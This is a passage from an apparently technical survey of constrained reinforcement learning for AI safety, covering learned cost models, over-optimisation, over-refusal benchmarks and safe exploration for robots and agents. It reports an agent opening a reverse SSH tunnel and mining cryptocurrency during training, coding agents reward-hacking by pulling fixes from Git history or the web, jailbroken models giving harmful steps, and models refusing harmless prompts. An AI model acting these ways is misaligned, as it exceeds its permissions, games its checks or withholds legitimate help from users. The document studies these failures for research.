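The experiments used GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other came from a classifier that compared the intent of the two replies. With five random seeds, the constrained method beat PPO with fixed weights on the two scores, even though the researchers used the same number of preliminary runs to tune each method. Thresholds 10% too high led to over-optimisation, while thresholds 10% too low made quality level off early. Another version needed only a single run, adjusting the thresholds along the way with occasional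 quality checks, but it sometimes settled on a combination that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version needs some access to the true objective. Even their measure of quality was an average of other automatic text metrics, not human ratings.

Dai, Chen and colleagues later tried the method with a single learned reward model. The multiplier kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. The error term predicts this failure, because two policies can have the same measured average and different true averages. The test was part of a comparison with the team's own method, so better tuning might have helped. Still, it shows that a proxy point found in one run may not correspond to the same quality in another, or even later in the same run.

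### Keywords and jailbreaks

Pandit and colleagues, whose CS-RLHF method combines a new cost model with a fixed penalty, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. One prompt asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock. The response said that this was impossible without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored the response 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe.

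To test the two cost models more widely, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each language model and had people check the ones that passed:

| Language model | Cost model | Passed as safe | Really safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91%) |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 (91%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 (94%) |

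The older cost model rejected most of the safe responses. This fits the keyword explanation, but a misplaced zero point could have the same effect. The older model was just as reliable as the new one when it did pass a response.

False alarms make a model less helpful, while missed harm lets a constraint appear to hold when it does not. The new cost model passed more harmful responses from the Safe RLHF language model in absolute numbers, 72 compared with 8 for the older one, so further training against it would have more harmful responses to reinforce. Accepting more safe answers while staying equally reliable is an improvement, but it does not make a cost model harder to exploit.

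Pandit and colleagues also blame the way Safe RLHF's cost model learns. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons but only k safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero. But Safe RLHF's loss includes both responses' labels with every comparison, so the labels' influence grows as well. If all the responses are safe, lowering every score by the same amount can satisfy the labels without changing any comparison. A real network may still make such mistakes, but the loss function does not force them.

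Users can increase the error too, by writing prompts unlike those in training. Pandit and colleagues tested both language models on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts and classified 98 of Safe RLHF's responses as unsafe, compared with 14 of CS-RLHF's. When asked how to launder money through a business, the Safe RLHF model produced a warning that this is highly illegal, followed by a description of transferring the money through a series of accounts. Even a perfect cost model would not have guaranteed safe answers here, because the constraint limits only the average cost over training prompts.

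However, the figures of 98 and 14 come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal for the CS-RLHF language model. When people compared responses to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, CS-RLHF's win rate for harmlessness was 59%. That is a clear advantage, but a much smaller one than the gap between 98 and 14 suggests. The comparison is inexact, because a preference between two responses is a different measure from a count of unsafe ones.

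### Training and testing with the same models

The problem of training and evaluating with the same model extends well beyond CS-RLHF. The Peking group released its Beaver reward and cost models, and other researchers now use them both to train new methods and to compare those methods.

In the tests by Du and colleagues, the cost model that updated λ and the one that scored the results were different networks, but both were trained on first-round Safe RLHF data. If the people who labelled those data overlooked a kind of harm, both networks could fail to detect it. Du and colleagues also ran a separate evaluation with GPT-4, which at least does not depend on the Beaver models.

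In the invented example, both versions of the policy would score perfectly when tested with the training cost model, even though one is harmful 10% of the time and the other 36%. A second cost model trained on the same data would catch only the harmful responses that the first one missed by chance. Rankings based on these scores therefore cannot distinguish a safer language model from one that merely fits the Beaver models' errors better.

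A claim that a method is safer needs support from a judge that had no part in the method's training, preferably people using a definition of harm that the cost model's designers did not write. Scores from the learned models are still informative, and sharing those models makes papers easier to compare.

### Fresh labels

New human labels address the cost model's error directly. Safe RLHF collected them before each round of training, but within a round the cost model stayed fixed while the policy moved away from the data that the cost model was trained on.

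Du and colleagues' bound on the constraint violation includes a term that is large when the trained policies give responses that the comparison data barely cover. They also describe a version of their method that collects new comparisons during training and rewards the policy for exploring unfamiliar responses. The bound for this version does not depend on the original data, but it contains the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses. For a language model, this product is far too large for the bound to be useful.

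Auditing takes fewer labels than retraining. In the invented example, people who labeled 100 random responses from the current policy would find about 36 harmful ones, give or take 5, while the cost model detects none. Developers could add the estimated error to the measured cost before updating λ, or stop training and collect new data. Rare harm is harder to track, because reliably telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes more than 1,000 labels for each version of the model.

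Moskovitz and colleagues describe regular human ratings with early stopping as simple but expensive. The expense is easier to justify for a safety limit than for a small gain in helpfulness, because nothing else in the training loop shows when the limit has failed.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Training several cost models and trusting the most cautious one is cheaper. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did this with five reward models that learned from the same data but started from different random seeds. One version used the lowest of the five scores. Another used the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

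score = mean − w × variance

Both versions prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, they only reduced it on their own, but they prevented it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

The cautious choice for costs is to use the highest score in the ensemble. Suppose five cost models each misclassify 10% of harmful responses and 10% of safe ones, as in the invented example. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss a harmful response only once in 100,000 times, but taking the highest score would also flag 41% of safe responses. If all five made the same mistakes, the ensemble would be no better than a single model.

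Real ensembles fall somewhere in between, and their members tend to make the same mistakes because they share training data. Coste and colleagues varied only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. If one cost model has learned to rely on keywords, four more trained on the same data with different seeds will probably rely on keywords too. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that over-optimisation continued with ensembles of four reward models, and they attribute this to the models overestimating the same unfamiliar responses.

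Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into a single model. Their method, PET, repeatedly uses the reward model to select the best of several responses, then retrains it to score the selected responses lower relative to a reference policy's responses. The model must also keep predicting the human comparisons, so it can lower a score only where the data allow it. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one.

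PPO also worked well with this reward model and no KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the original data. A pessimistic cost model would instead raise the cost of responses the policy favors, unless the labels showed they were safe. Xu and colleagues tested only rewards. Their guarantee applies only to policies whose responses the data cover, so it offers little protection against a new kind of jailbreak.

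Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), developed by Dai, Chen and colleagues, uses an explicit boundary instead. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. During PPO, any token that these data do not support gets the lowest possible value, while supported tokens keep their normal values. The gold score kept rising with all three sizes of proxy. However, BSPO assumes the reward model is accurate on familiar responses, and the researchers note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported responses.

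### KL limits

Safe RLHF already has a KL penalty, and Aouad and colleagues' results support matching such limits to the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended training at a lower KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

KL divergence measures how much the response probabilities have changed, but not whether they moved towards responses that the cost model misjudges. In the invented example, the shift from 10% to 36% harmful is a KL divergence of only 0.24. Picking the better of two responses gives 0.19, by the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n. A limit strict enough to prevent the shift would therefore leave little room for any improvement.

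In the BSPO experiments, the KL penalty failed to prevent over-optimisation at KL distances where BSPO still worked. KL distance does not reliably indicate whether a response resembles the reward model's training data. A KL limit can still help slow over-optimisation, especially alongside an ensemble, but it cannot replace checks on harm.

### Does the same thing happen to robots?

A badly specified simulator cost, such as the one that ignores Safety Gym's vases, can cause a similar failure. If c is the damage a designer would care about, the error is the damage to vases, which can grow as the robot learns shorter routes through them. The measured cost stays the same as this damage grows, so λ does not adjust for it.

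This error is much easier to repair than one in a learned cost model. A designer who watches a recording can see the broken vase and add the missing penalty in a line of code, and the penalty then applies to every future policy. Retraining a cost model on one kind of missed harm may also change its scores for many other responses.

Some robotic systems also use a safety critic, a network that predicts how much cost will follow from the current situation. Its predictions can be wrong, but the simulator later provides the actual cost. Moskovitz and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-2, where inaccurate predictions early in training could lead to wrong estimates of whether the agent was meeting its constraints. They replaced the predictions with the scores the agent later received. This works for a robot with an exact cost, but in Safe RLHF the final score comes from the cost model itself.

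*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* offers a more general defence, motivated partly by policies trained in simulation and run elsewhere. It trains the policy against the worst objective within a chosen distance of the estimated one. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is the special case in which only the multiplier can vary and the cost stays as measured. Also letting the cost vary would protect against some errors, but the designer has to decide in advance how large they might be.

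The closest equivalent in robotics is a robot trained with a learned cost, like those that Li, Ruan and Geng trained. Some of the gap they found between learned and true cost came from the scale of the scores and would have existed without any exploitation. Because the simulator also records the true cost, a similar experiment could measure the average error after every update and show directly whether it grows during training.

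## Robots that stop and models that refuse

Training can also fail by producing an agent that is safe but of little use. In Safety Gym, PPO with a multiplier kept the four-legged robot Doggo close to its cost limit, but Doggo's normalised return was 0.0. A language model can lower its measured cost by refusing requests it could have answered safely, which is known as over-refusal. The basic constraint allows both results because it caps the cost but sets no minimum for the reward.

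### Why Doggo got nowhere

Ray and colleagues report these averages over the six Doggo environments, all relative to ordinary PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 0.688 | 1.513 | 1.029 |
| CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |

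Doggo learned to walk with ordinary PPO, and the simpler Point robot, trained with a Lagrange multiplier, learned to avoid hazards and still reach goals. The algorithms failed only when a robot had to learn to walk and to avoid hazards at the same time.

The simulator rewards getting closer to the goal, so a return of roughly zero could mean that Doggo stood still or that it wandered about without getting any nearer.

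A multiplier λ on unsafe steps could cause this. Suppose an early, clumsy gait earns 5 points per episode and causes 50 unsafe steps, while standing still earns nothing and causes none. The clumsy gait is then worth 5 − 50λ, so standing still is better once λ exceeds 0.1. A skilled gait that earns 20 points with 20 unsafe steps is better than standing still at any λ below 1, but the robot has to walk clumsily before it can walk well. If λ is 0.5, the easiest way for a clumsy robot to improve its score is to stop, even though the best policy is to walk skilfully.

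A multiplier that overshoots and falls slowly makes this worse. The penalty stays high after the robot has stopped, and by the time it drops, the policy may be less varied and the robot may rarely try to walk. Doggo's result suggests that an adaptive penalty, like a fixed one, can stop an agent from learning. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel later got good rewards from Doggo with a better-damped multiplier, although their cost limits were at least twice as high.

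### How a language model becomes too cautious

A language model can already answer questions when constrained training starts, so a high λ changes how likely it is to give each response. In the earlier three-response example, the careful answer had a higher reward than the refusal but also a higher cost, so the refusal scores higher once λ exceeds 4/3. With the KL penalty included, 73% of responses were refusals when λ was 2.

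The model is still able to answer, so it should start answering again if λ falls and training continues. If training ends while λ is still too high, the released model remains overly cautious.

Over-refusal is also easier to overlook than a robot that makes no progress. Suppose 2% of prompts are harmless but sound dangerous, and refusing one of them loses 2 points of reward. A model that refuses them all loses only 0.04 points per prompt, averaged over all prompts. Dai and colleagues recognised that a refusal can be safe but unhelpful, and said they wanted a model that was "helpful, safe, and willing to respond". Their main results include helpfulness ratings and the rate of harmful responses, but not how often the model refused harmless prompts.

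### Is there always a safe option?

A constrained problem is feasible if at least one policy meets the limit. If none does, λ keeps rising, so the reward has less and less influence on training, which increasingly just minimises cost.

Language models seem able to satisfy a safety constraint easily by refusing. Du and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly below the cost threshold, because a model could refuse harmful questions, at some loss of helpfulness. This is reasonable, but it depends on how the cost model scores refusals. If every refusal scores −2, refusing everything meets a threshold of 0 but not one of −3.

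Safe RLHF's cost model, which tends to react to alarming words, scores even some refusals as harmful. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user wants to obtain sensitive information from government databases. The language model refuses, calls social engineering dangerous and unethical, and tells the user not to attempt it. The cost model gave this reply a score of 0.70, and any score above zero counts as unsafe.

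Robots often have no equivalent of a refusal. In Safety Gym, hazard zones and pillars stay where they are, so a robot that stops in a clear spot can stay safe from them. It has to keep out of the way of gremlins, though, because they move. Similarly, a car that stops in its lane on a motorway is in the path of the traffic behind. Its safe option is to pull over, which it has to learn to do.

Refusing looks safer than stopping partly because a cost model scores only the text of a response, not what happens to the user afterwards. One of Ray and colleagues' examples of a safety requirement is that question-answering systems should not give false or misleading answers about medical emergencies. A system that refuses all such questions meets this requirement, but someone who asks how to slow severe bleeding until an ambulance arrives could die without an answer. None of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories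 is about withholding help, so its cost model is unlikely to penalise the refusal.

Stopping can also do harm when a language model acts as an agent. If the agent has deleted a company's old customer records and is halfway through copying the new ones, refusing to continue could leave the company without a complete set. Like the car, the agent needs a safe way to stop, such as restoring a backup, but one may not always exist.

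The claim that a language model can nearly always meet its constraint is therefore mostly true when the constraint limits measured cost, but not when it limits harm. If the cost included the harm of not answering, some prompts would have no safe response. For example, a model that does not know how to treat an injury could do harm whether it guesses or does not answer.

### Measured rates of over-refusal

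XSTest is a standard test for over-refusal. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), it has 250 harmless prompts that sound unsafe and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, includes 600 toxic prompts for the same reason.

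Pandit and colleagues had people judge responses to XSTest from Safe RLHF and from their own method, CS-RLHF:

| Language model | Unsafe prompts not refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 21 of 200 (10.5%) | 29 of 250 (11.6%) |
| CS-RLHF | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 25 of 250 (10.0%) |

CS-RLHF handled the unsafe prompts better without refusing more of the harmless ones. The difference of four harmless prompts is small enough to be chance. The table has no results for the model before safety training, so it does not show how much over-refusal the constraint caused.

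XSTest may also miss some of CS-RLHF's caution. The CS-RLHF cost model learned to treat any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This rule most affects requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, but XSTest's harmless prompts mainly test whether a model reacts to alarming words.

Measured over-refusal also depends on the judge. The cost model used in CS-RLHF training scored the language model's responses to 241 of the 250 harmless prompts as correct, while people scored 225 as correct. Developers who relied on the cost model would have underestimated over-refusal by more than half.

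Over-refusal can also occur in training without a multiplier. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used DPO on pairs of responses after supervised fine-tuning. The share of unsafe responses on WildChat, a set of user conversations, fell from 14.05% to 5.78%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 8.16% to 19.33%. With a more standard way of choosing the training pairs, the model reached 100% safety but refused up to 48% of the harmless prompts.

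*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trains on pairs, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them so that the safe one is preferred. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety but say that this strictness comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

In theory, this method should not favour refusals over other safe responses. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the method's ideal policy, which has the same form as the best policy for a fixed penalty, but with an indicator cost and a very large weight. A refusal and a careful answer both have a cost of 0, so only their rewards and original probabilities determine which is more likely. The excess caution probably comes from the training pairs. If the safe response in many swapped pairs is a refusal,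 the network may learn to refuse anything that resembles those prompts.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing safety-oriented DPO. The paper uses reward and cost models to choose preference pairs in which the winning response is safe, helpful and natural for the model, so that training does not simply reinforce refusals.

### Rewarding safe help

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. It gave detailed instructions for remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question looked like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details when given the first wording, but pointed to safety standards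 and offered to draw up a checklist for equipment suppliers.

The new method, safe-completion training, starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward:

reward = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the response follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly through a clear explanation and useful alternatives. With some invented scores, the rule works like this:

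| Response to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Safe general overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A bare refusal now receives little reward. The rule has no threshold or multiplier. It ranks responses in the same order as log h + log s, so it behaves like a fixed penalty that grows without limit as s approaches zero. However, the last row shows that a minor violation can still increase the reward if it makes the response helpful enough. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but the reward alone does not enforce them.

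They compared two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version. People judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
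| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The controlled test is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differed in many other ways. In the controlled test, safe-completion training also reduced the share of clearly unsafe responses by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated judge rated the two models from that test about equally safe, but rated the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

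These results do not show how much less often the model refused. The automated judge gave 1 point for helpfulness to a bare refusal and up to 3 to a response with useful alternatives, so a model could improve its score by refusing more politely and constructively. The largest gain in the controlled test, more than a point, came on malicious prompts, where refusing is often right, while the gains on harmless prompts were small.

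*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's existing decisions about which prompts to refuse, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to improve those decisions. They reward a model for exploring unsafe ideas in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer, which helps it tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They report less over-refusal and better resistance to attacks that manipulate the reasoning.

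### Would a minimum level of helpfulness help?

In theory, adding a second constraint that requires the average reward R(π) to be at least b does not reduce over-refusal if it uses the same reward and prompts as the main objective. Constrained training already maximizes that reward within the cost limit. If the maximum is at least b, the best policy already meets the second constraint and stays the same. If it is below b, no policy can meet both constraints.

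The Lagrangian leads to the same conclusion. With a multiplier μ for the new constraint, and leaving out constants, it becomes:

(1 + μ) R(π) − λ C(π)

This has the same best policy as an ordinary penalty with weight λ/(1 + μ). The second constraint could still help if λ is too high during training, but only by weakening the penalty.

A second constraint is more useful if it measures something that the average reward hides, such as refusals on harmless prompts. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Every Sample Counts*. They required the model's probability of refusing to be above a minimum for every unsafe training prompt and below a maximum for every safe one. Within those limits, training kept the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Each training example had its own multiplier, so training could give a difficult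 prompt more weight without making the model more cautious everywhere.

The resulting model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with limits on the average, or with the other methods tested, reduced the win rate by 9%. Hounie and colleagues also scored responses to a separate set of prompts with a Safe RLHF cost model, which classed 96% as harmless with the per-prompt limits, compared with 53% and 78% for two versions with average limits.

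This comparison is good evidence for setting limits prompt by prompt, but weaker evidence for the second constraint, because it does not isolate the effect of the maximum on refusals. In addition, AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, so a model could score well on it and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

A limit on refusals is still worth adding for prompts that developers can confidently label as harmless, ideally including many that sound dangerous. It would be less suitable for the pyrotechnics question, which could come from a professional or from someone planning an attack. For prompts like that, it makes more sense to score the response for safety and helpfulness than to decide in advance whether the model should refuse.

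## Harm during training and language models that act

Most of the comparisons so far concern a policy's behavior after training. But a robot that learns by trial and error in a real workshop can injure someone while it is still learning. Preventing such harm is the problem of safe exploration, which Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to study. In 2019 most agents trained in simulators, where a crash harms no one. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move to the real world, because interactions between AI systems and people are hard to simulate well.

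### Counting every cost

To measure harm over a whole training run, they used the cost rate:

cost rate = sum of all costs during training / total number of steps

Episodes in Safety Gym last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 unsafe steps, so a robot that averaged exactly the limit throughout training would have a cost rate of 0.025. That rate still allows a lot of harm, because the two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and 250,000 of those would be unsafe.

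The cost rate includes every cost, not only those above the limit. Ray and colleagues argued that equal sums of costs usually carry equal risk. A robot that averages 24 unsafe steps per episode and one that averages 2 both have no excess cost, but the first takes twelve times as many unsafe steps. Dividing total cost by the number of steps lets researchers compare runs of different lengths, although a very long run can have a low rate despite harm early in training. A run whose cost varies widely can also have the same rate as a steady one.

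Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the cost rate does not measure how long each violation lasts. In their example, two paths have similar total costs, but one robot spends eight steps in a row in the unsafe zone and the other never spends more than three. They argue that long violations do more harm and teach the robot less about where the boundary is. Their alternative measures the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode as a share of the episode's length. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these values over batches. This measure suits a robot that slowly overheats, but it is less suited to one that knocks people over, because a single unsafe step is enough to cause that harm.

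Constraints reduced harm during training in Safety Gym but were far from eliminating it. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 0.245 times that of ordinary PPO, and CPO's was 0.646 times. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms with no stored experience and no model of the world have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. *SafeDojo* predicts the costs of a robot's actions in a learned video model, so the robot can make some of its mistakes there.

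### Harmful samples that reach no user

Safe exploration matters much less for a chatbot than for a robot, because the chatbot's harmful responses during training reach no user. The main people at risk are the workers who have to read them. Roughly half of the labelled responses in Safe RLHF's first round were harmful. An indicator cost, which counts each harmful response as 1, would therefore average about 0.5, twenty times the limit in Safety Gym. Yet finding many harmful responses before release, which is the aim of red-teaming, can be a good sign, because developers can then train the model to avoid them.

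*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that control robots, calls the physical consequences of unsafe exploration "qualitatively different" from those of generating text. For a chatbot, the harm that matters comes after release, when people who want harmful answers can choose the prompts. Its average cost on training prompts is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack, so a lower cost rate during training would do little for its users. In Safety Gym, the cost at the end of training is a good guide to the cost on new layouts, because the same random generator produces both sets of layouts and nobody places hazards to defeat a particular robot.

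### Agents with live tools

Like a robot, a language model can cause harm during training if it runs code or uses a network while it learns. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident in the training of ROME, an Alibaba model that carries out programming tasks by issuing commands. The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the training curves. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

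The developers first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, and the firewall's timestamps consistently matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. From the logs, the developers found that the agent had started these actions itself. In one case, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This gives an outside machine access through a connection made from inside the network, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop it. The agent also used GPUs on the training system to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts did not include instructions to open a tunnel or mine, and its tasks did not require either.

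The logs and timestamps are good evidence that the agent did these things, but weaker evidence of why. The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. But mining does not help complete a programming task, so rewarding completed tasks would not directly encourage it. The model may have seen such commands in its earlier training data and tried them occasionally. When an episode succeeds, reinforcement learning tends to make all of its actions more likely, including irrelevant ones.

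The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden traps. In a code-editing task, for example, changing a protected system file might look like a shortcut. The team then produced examples of safe solutions for the model to learn from.

Several papers from 2026 report a different unwanted effect. Coding agents usually earn reward by making tests pass, and some of them did this by looking up the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports this in both training and evaluation. On one task, the model used a Git command to display the official fix in the project's history, and on another it copied a finished implementation from a build folder. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes unrestricted pilot runs in which agents connected to the original repository and searched public code-hosting sites for the fix. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents downloaded the source code from GitHub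 during training.

Reading public code does little direct harm, but it makes the reward misleading and shows that agents will use network access in ways their developers did not intend. *The Missing Half* (2026) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking from a broader class of risks during training, in which a model harms files, systems or networks because of incentives not specified in the reward, such as self-interest or conflicting goals. ROME's tunnel and mining fit the broader class better, since neither gave the agent a way to cheat on its tests.

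The usual defence is to change the environment. *Agent Lightning v1.0* disabled Git commands, hid the project history and blocked outbound connections except to approved services. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also isolated its agents from the network and removed later versions of the code. Its developers then searched their training environments and found many weaknesses that the clean-up had missed and that they had not seen agents use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) likewise warns that closing known leaks is not enough, because a better policy may discover shortcuts nobody anticipated. It therefore logs every command, network access and edit.

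Blocking an agent's network access, like putting a fence around a robot, is a better safeguard against rare and serious harm than a constraint on the average number of violations per episode. Suppose an agent opens a tunnel in one episode out of 10,000, and training updates the multiplier λ after every 500 episodes. About 95% of the updates would use episodes with no violations, and an average of 0.0001 would satisfy almost any threshold. A constraint is more useful for harm that is frequent but mild, such as sending too many requests to somebody else's website.

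### From one response to many actions

Safe RLHF assigns a response's whole cost to its last token. But an agent that makes 50 tool calls can do harm at any of them, and the cause may be a much earlier action. Chua and colleagues therefore define each constraint for a language agent as a limit on cumulative cost, as in robotics. They discount future costs, so a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is at most 1.

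Discounting is risky when the most serious actions come late. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, deleting a database at step 300 counts for only about 5% of what it would at the start. Safety Gym limits the undiscounted sum of costs, which is a better choice for an agent whose last step might be to publish a program or send a payment.

A longer task also makes it more useful to have a critic that predicts future cost. Suppose an agent can give itself administrator rights early in a task. If it does, 20% of runs end with a deleted database, compared with 1% if it does not. The deletion has a cost of 1, and the agent currently takes the rights in half of its runs. The critic's predictions are:

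| Point in the run | Expected future cost |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0.105 |
| After taking administrator rights | 0.20 |
| After continuing without them | 0.01 |

Taking the rights raises the expected cost by 0.095, so training can penalise that decision directly, even in a run where nothing goes wrong. With λ at 10, the penalty would be 0.95 points of reward. Without a critic, the penalty would fall on every action in the runs that ended in a deletion, and training would need many more runs to single out the responsible action.

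Tracking the remaining safety budget, as Sauté does for robots, can also help a language-model agent, which may not see everything it has done. ROME's command-line system compresses old text to save space and gives some subtasks to sub-agents with separate contexts. After compression, the agent's context may no longer show that it has already made nine risky changes, and a sub-agent may never have had this information. A counter outside the text would preserve it. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) already trains language models with a budget that it adapts for each prompt, although that budget limits the number of reasoning tokens rather than harm.

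The cost function can also be more exact for an agent than for a chatbot. Part of ROME's training data came from simulated file and billing systems, which a program can read. A program could compare the files before and after each command and detect a deletion as reliably as Safety Gym detects a collision. It could not judge whether an email the agent wrote was cruel or misleading, so that part of the cost would still need a learned model or a person.

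Chua and colleagues tested their own approach only in a small text-based grid of rooms. Larger tests of constrained training over many steps have used robots with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained training to such a robot. Three of them, Jiaming Ji, Josef Dai and Yaodong Yang, had also worked on Safe RLHF, and the training method draws on it, including the division by 1 + λ. The experiment therefore tests nearly the same algorithm on a pretrained policy, but with costs from a simulator instead of learned costs.

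SafeVLA's policy started from SPOC, a model that had learned household tasks by imitating millions of frames of expert behaviour. It uses pretrained networks to process images and text. The part that combines their outputs and chooses actions has six transformer layers with a width of 512, or about 20 million parameters in a standard design. That is far fewer than the 7 billion in Safe RLHF's policy, so SafeVLA is better evidence about pretraining than about size.

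The robot worked in simulated houses. It had two cameras, 20 possible actions and at most 600 steps to complete each task. In one task it had to find an object, in another it had to pick up an object in front of it, and the Fetch task combined the two. The simulator reported five kinds of unsafe event:

- **Corners:** getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight space.
- **Blind spots:** hitting something that the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see.
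- **Fragile collections:** damaging or moving nearby objects while handling another one.
- **Critical points:** knocking down something in an unstable position, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** touching things like a hot stove.

Each violation has a cost of 1. To identify unstable objects, the code gives every object in the scene a tiny push, checks which ones move and puts everything back. The cost is exact partly because a simulator can run this test in the middle of an episode, which nobody could do in a real kitchen.

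Zhang and colleagues set each task's limit at 20% of the average cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same kind of base model for task success alone. FLaRe with a fixed penalty is the same method with a weight of 1 on cost. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode in houses that the robots had not seen during training:

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Fetch |
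|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |
| *Limit for SafeVLA* | *2.5* | *1.4* | *8.7* |

SafeVLA met all three limits and had the highest success rate on every task. Its total cost across the tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. On the object-finding task, halving the limit reduced SafeVLA's average cost to 1.2, less than a tenth of FLaRe's. Its success rate dropped to 82.2%, the same as FLaRe's.

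The comparison with the fixed penalty is less informative because it covers only one weight. On the Fetch task, the fixed penalty had a higher cost and a lower success rate than SafeVLA. If the weight were just too low, the robot should have succeeded more often, so the training process itself may have made a difference. Tests with several weights would be needed to find out whether it did.

With the ordinary multiplier, λ, the average cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there, while λ itself took longer to settle. PID control, which damped the oscillations of Safety Gym's robots, had no clear advantage here. On the task of picking up objects, it ended with a cost of 2.3, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary multiplier.

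### What the exact cost makes clear

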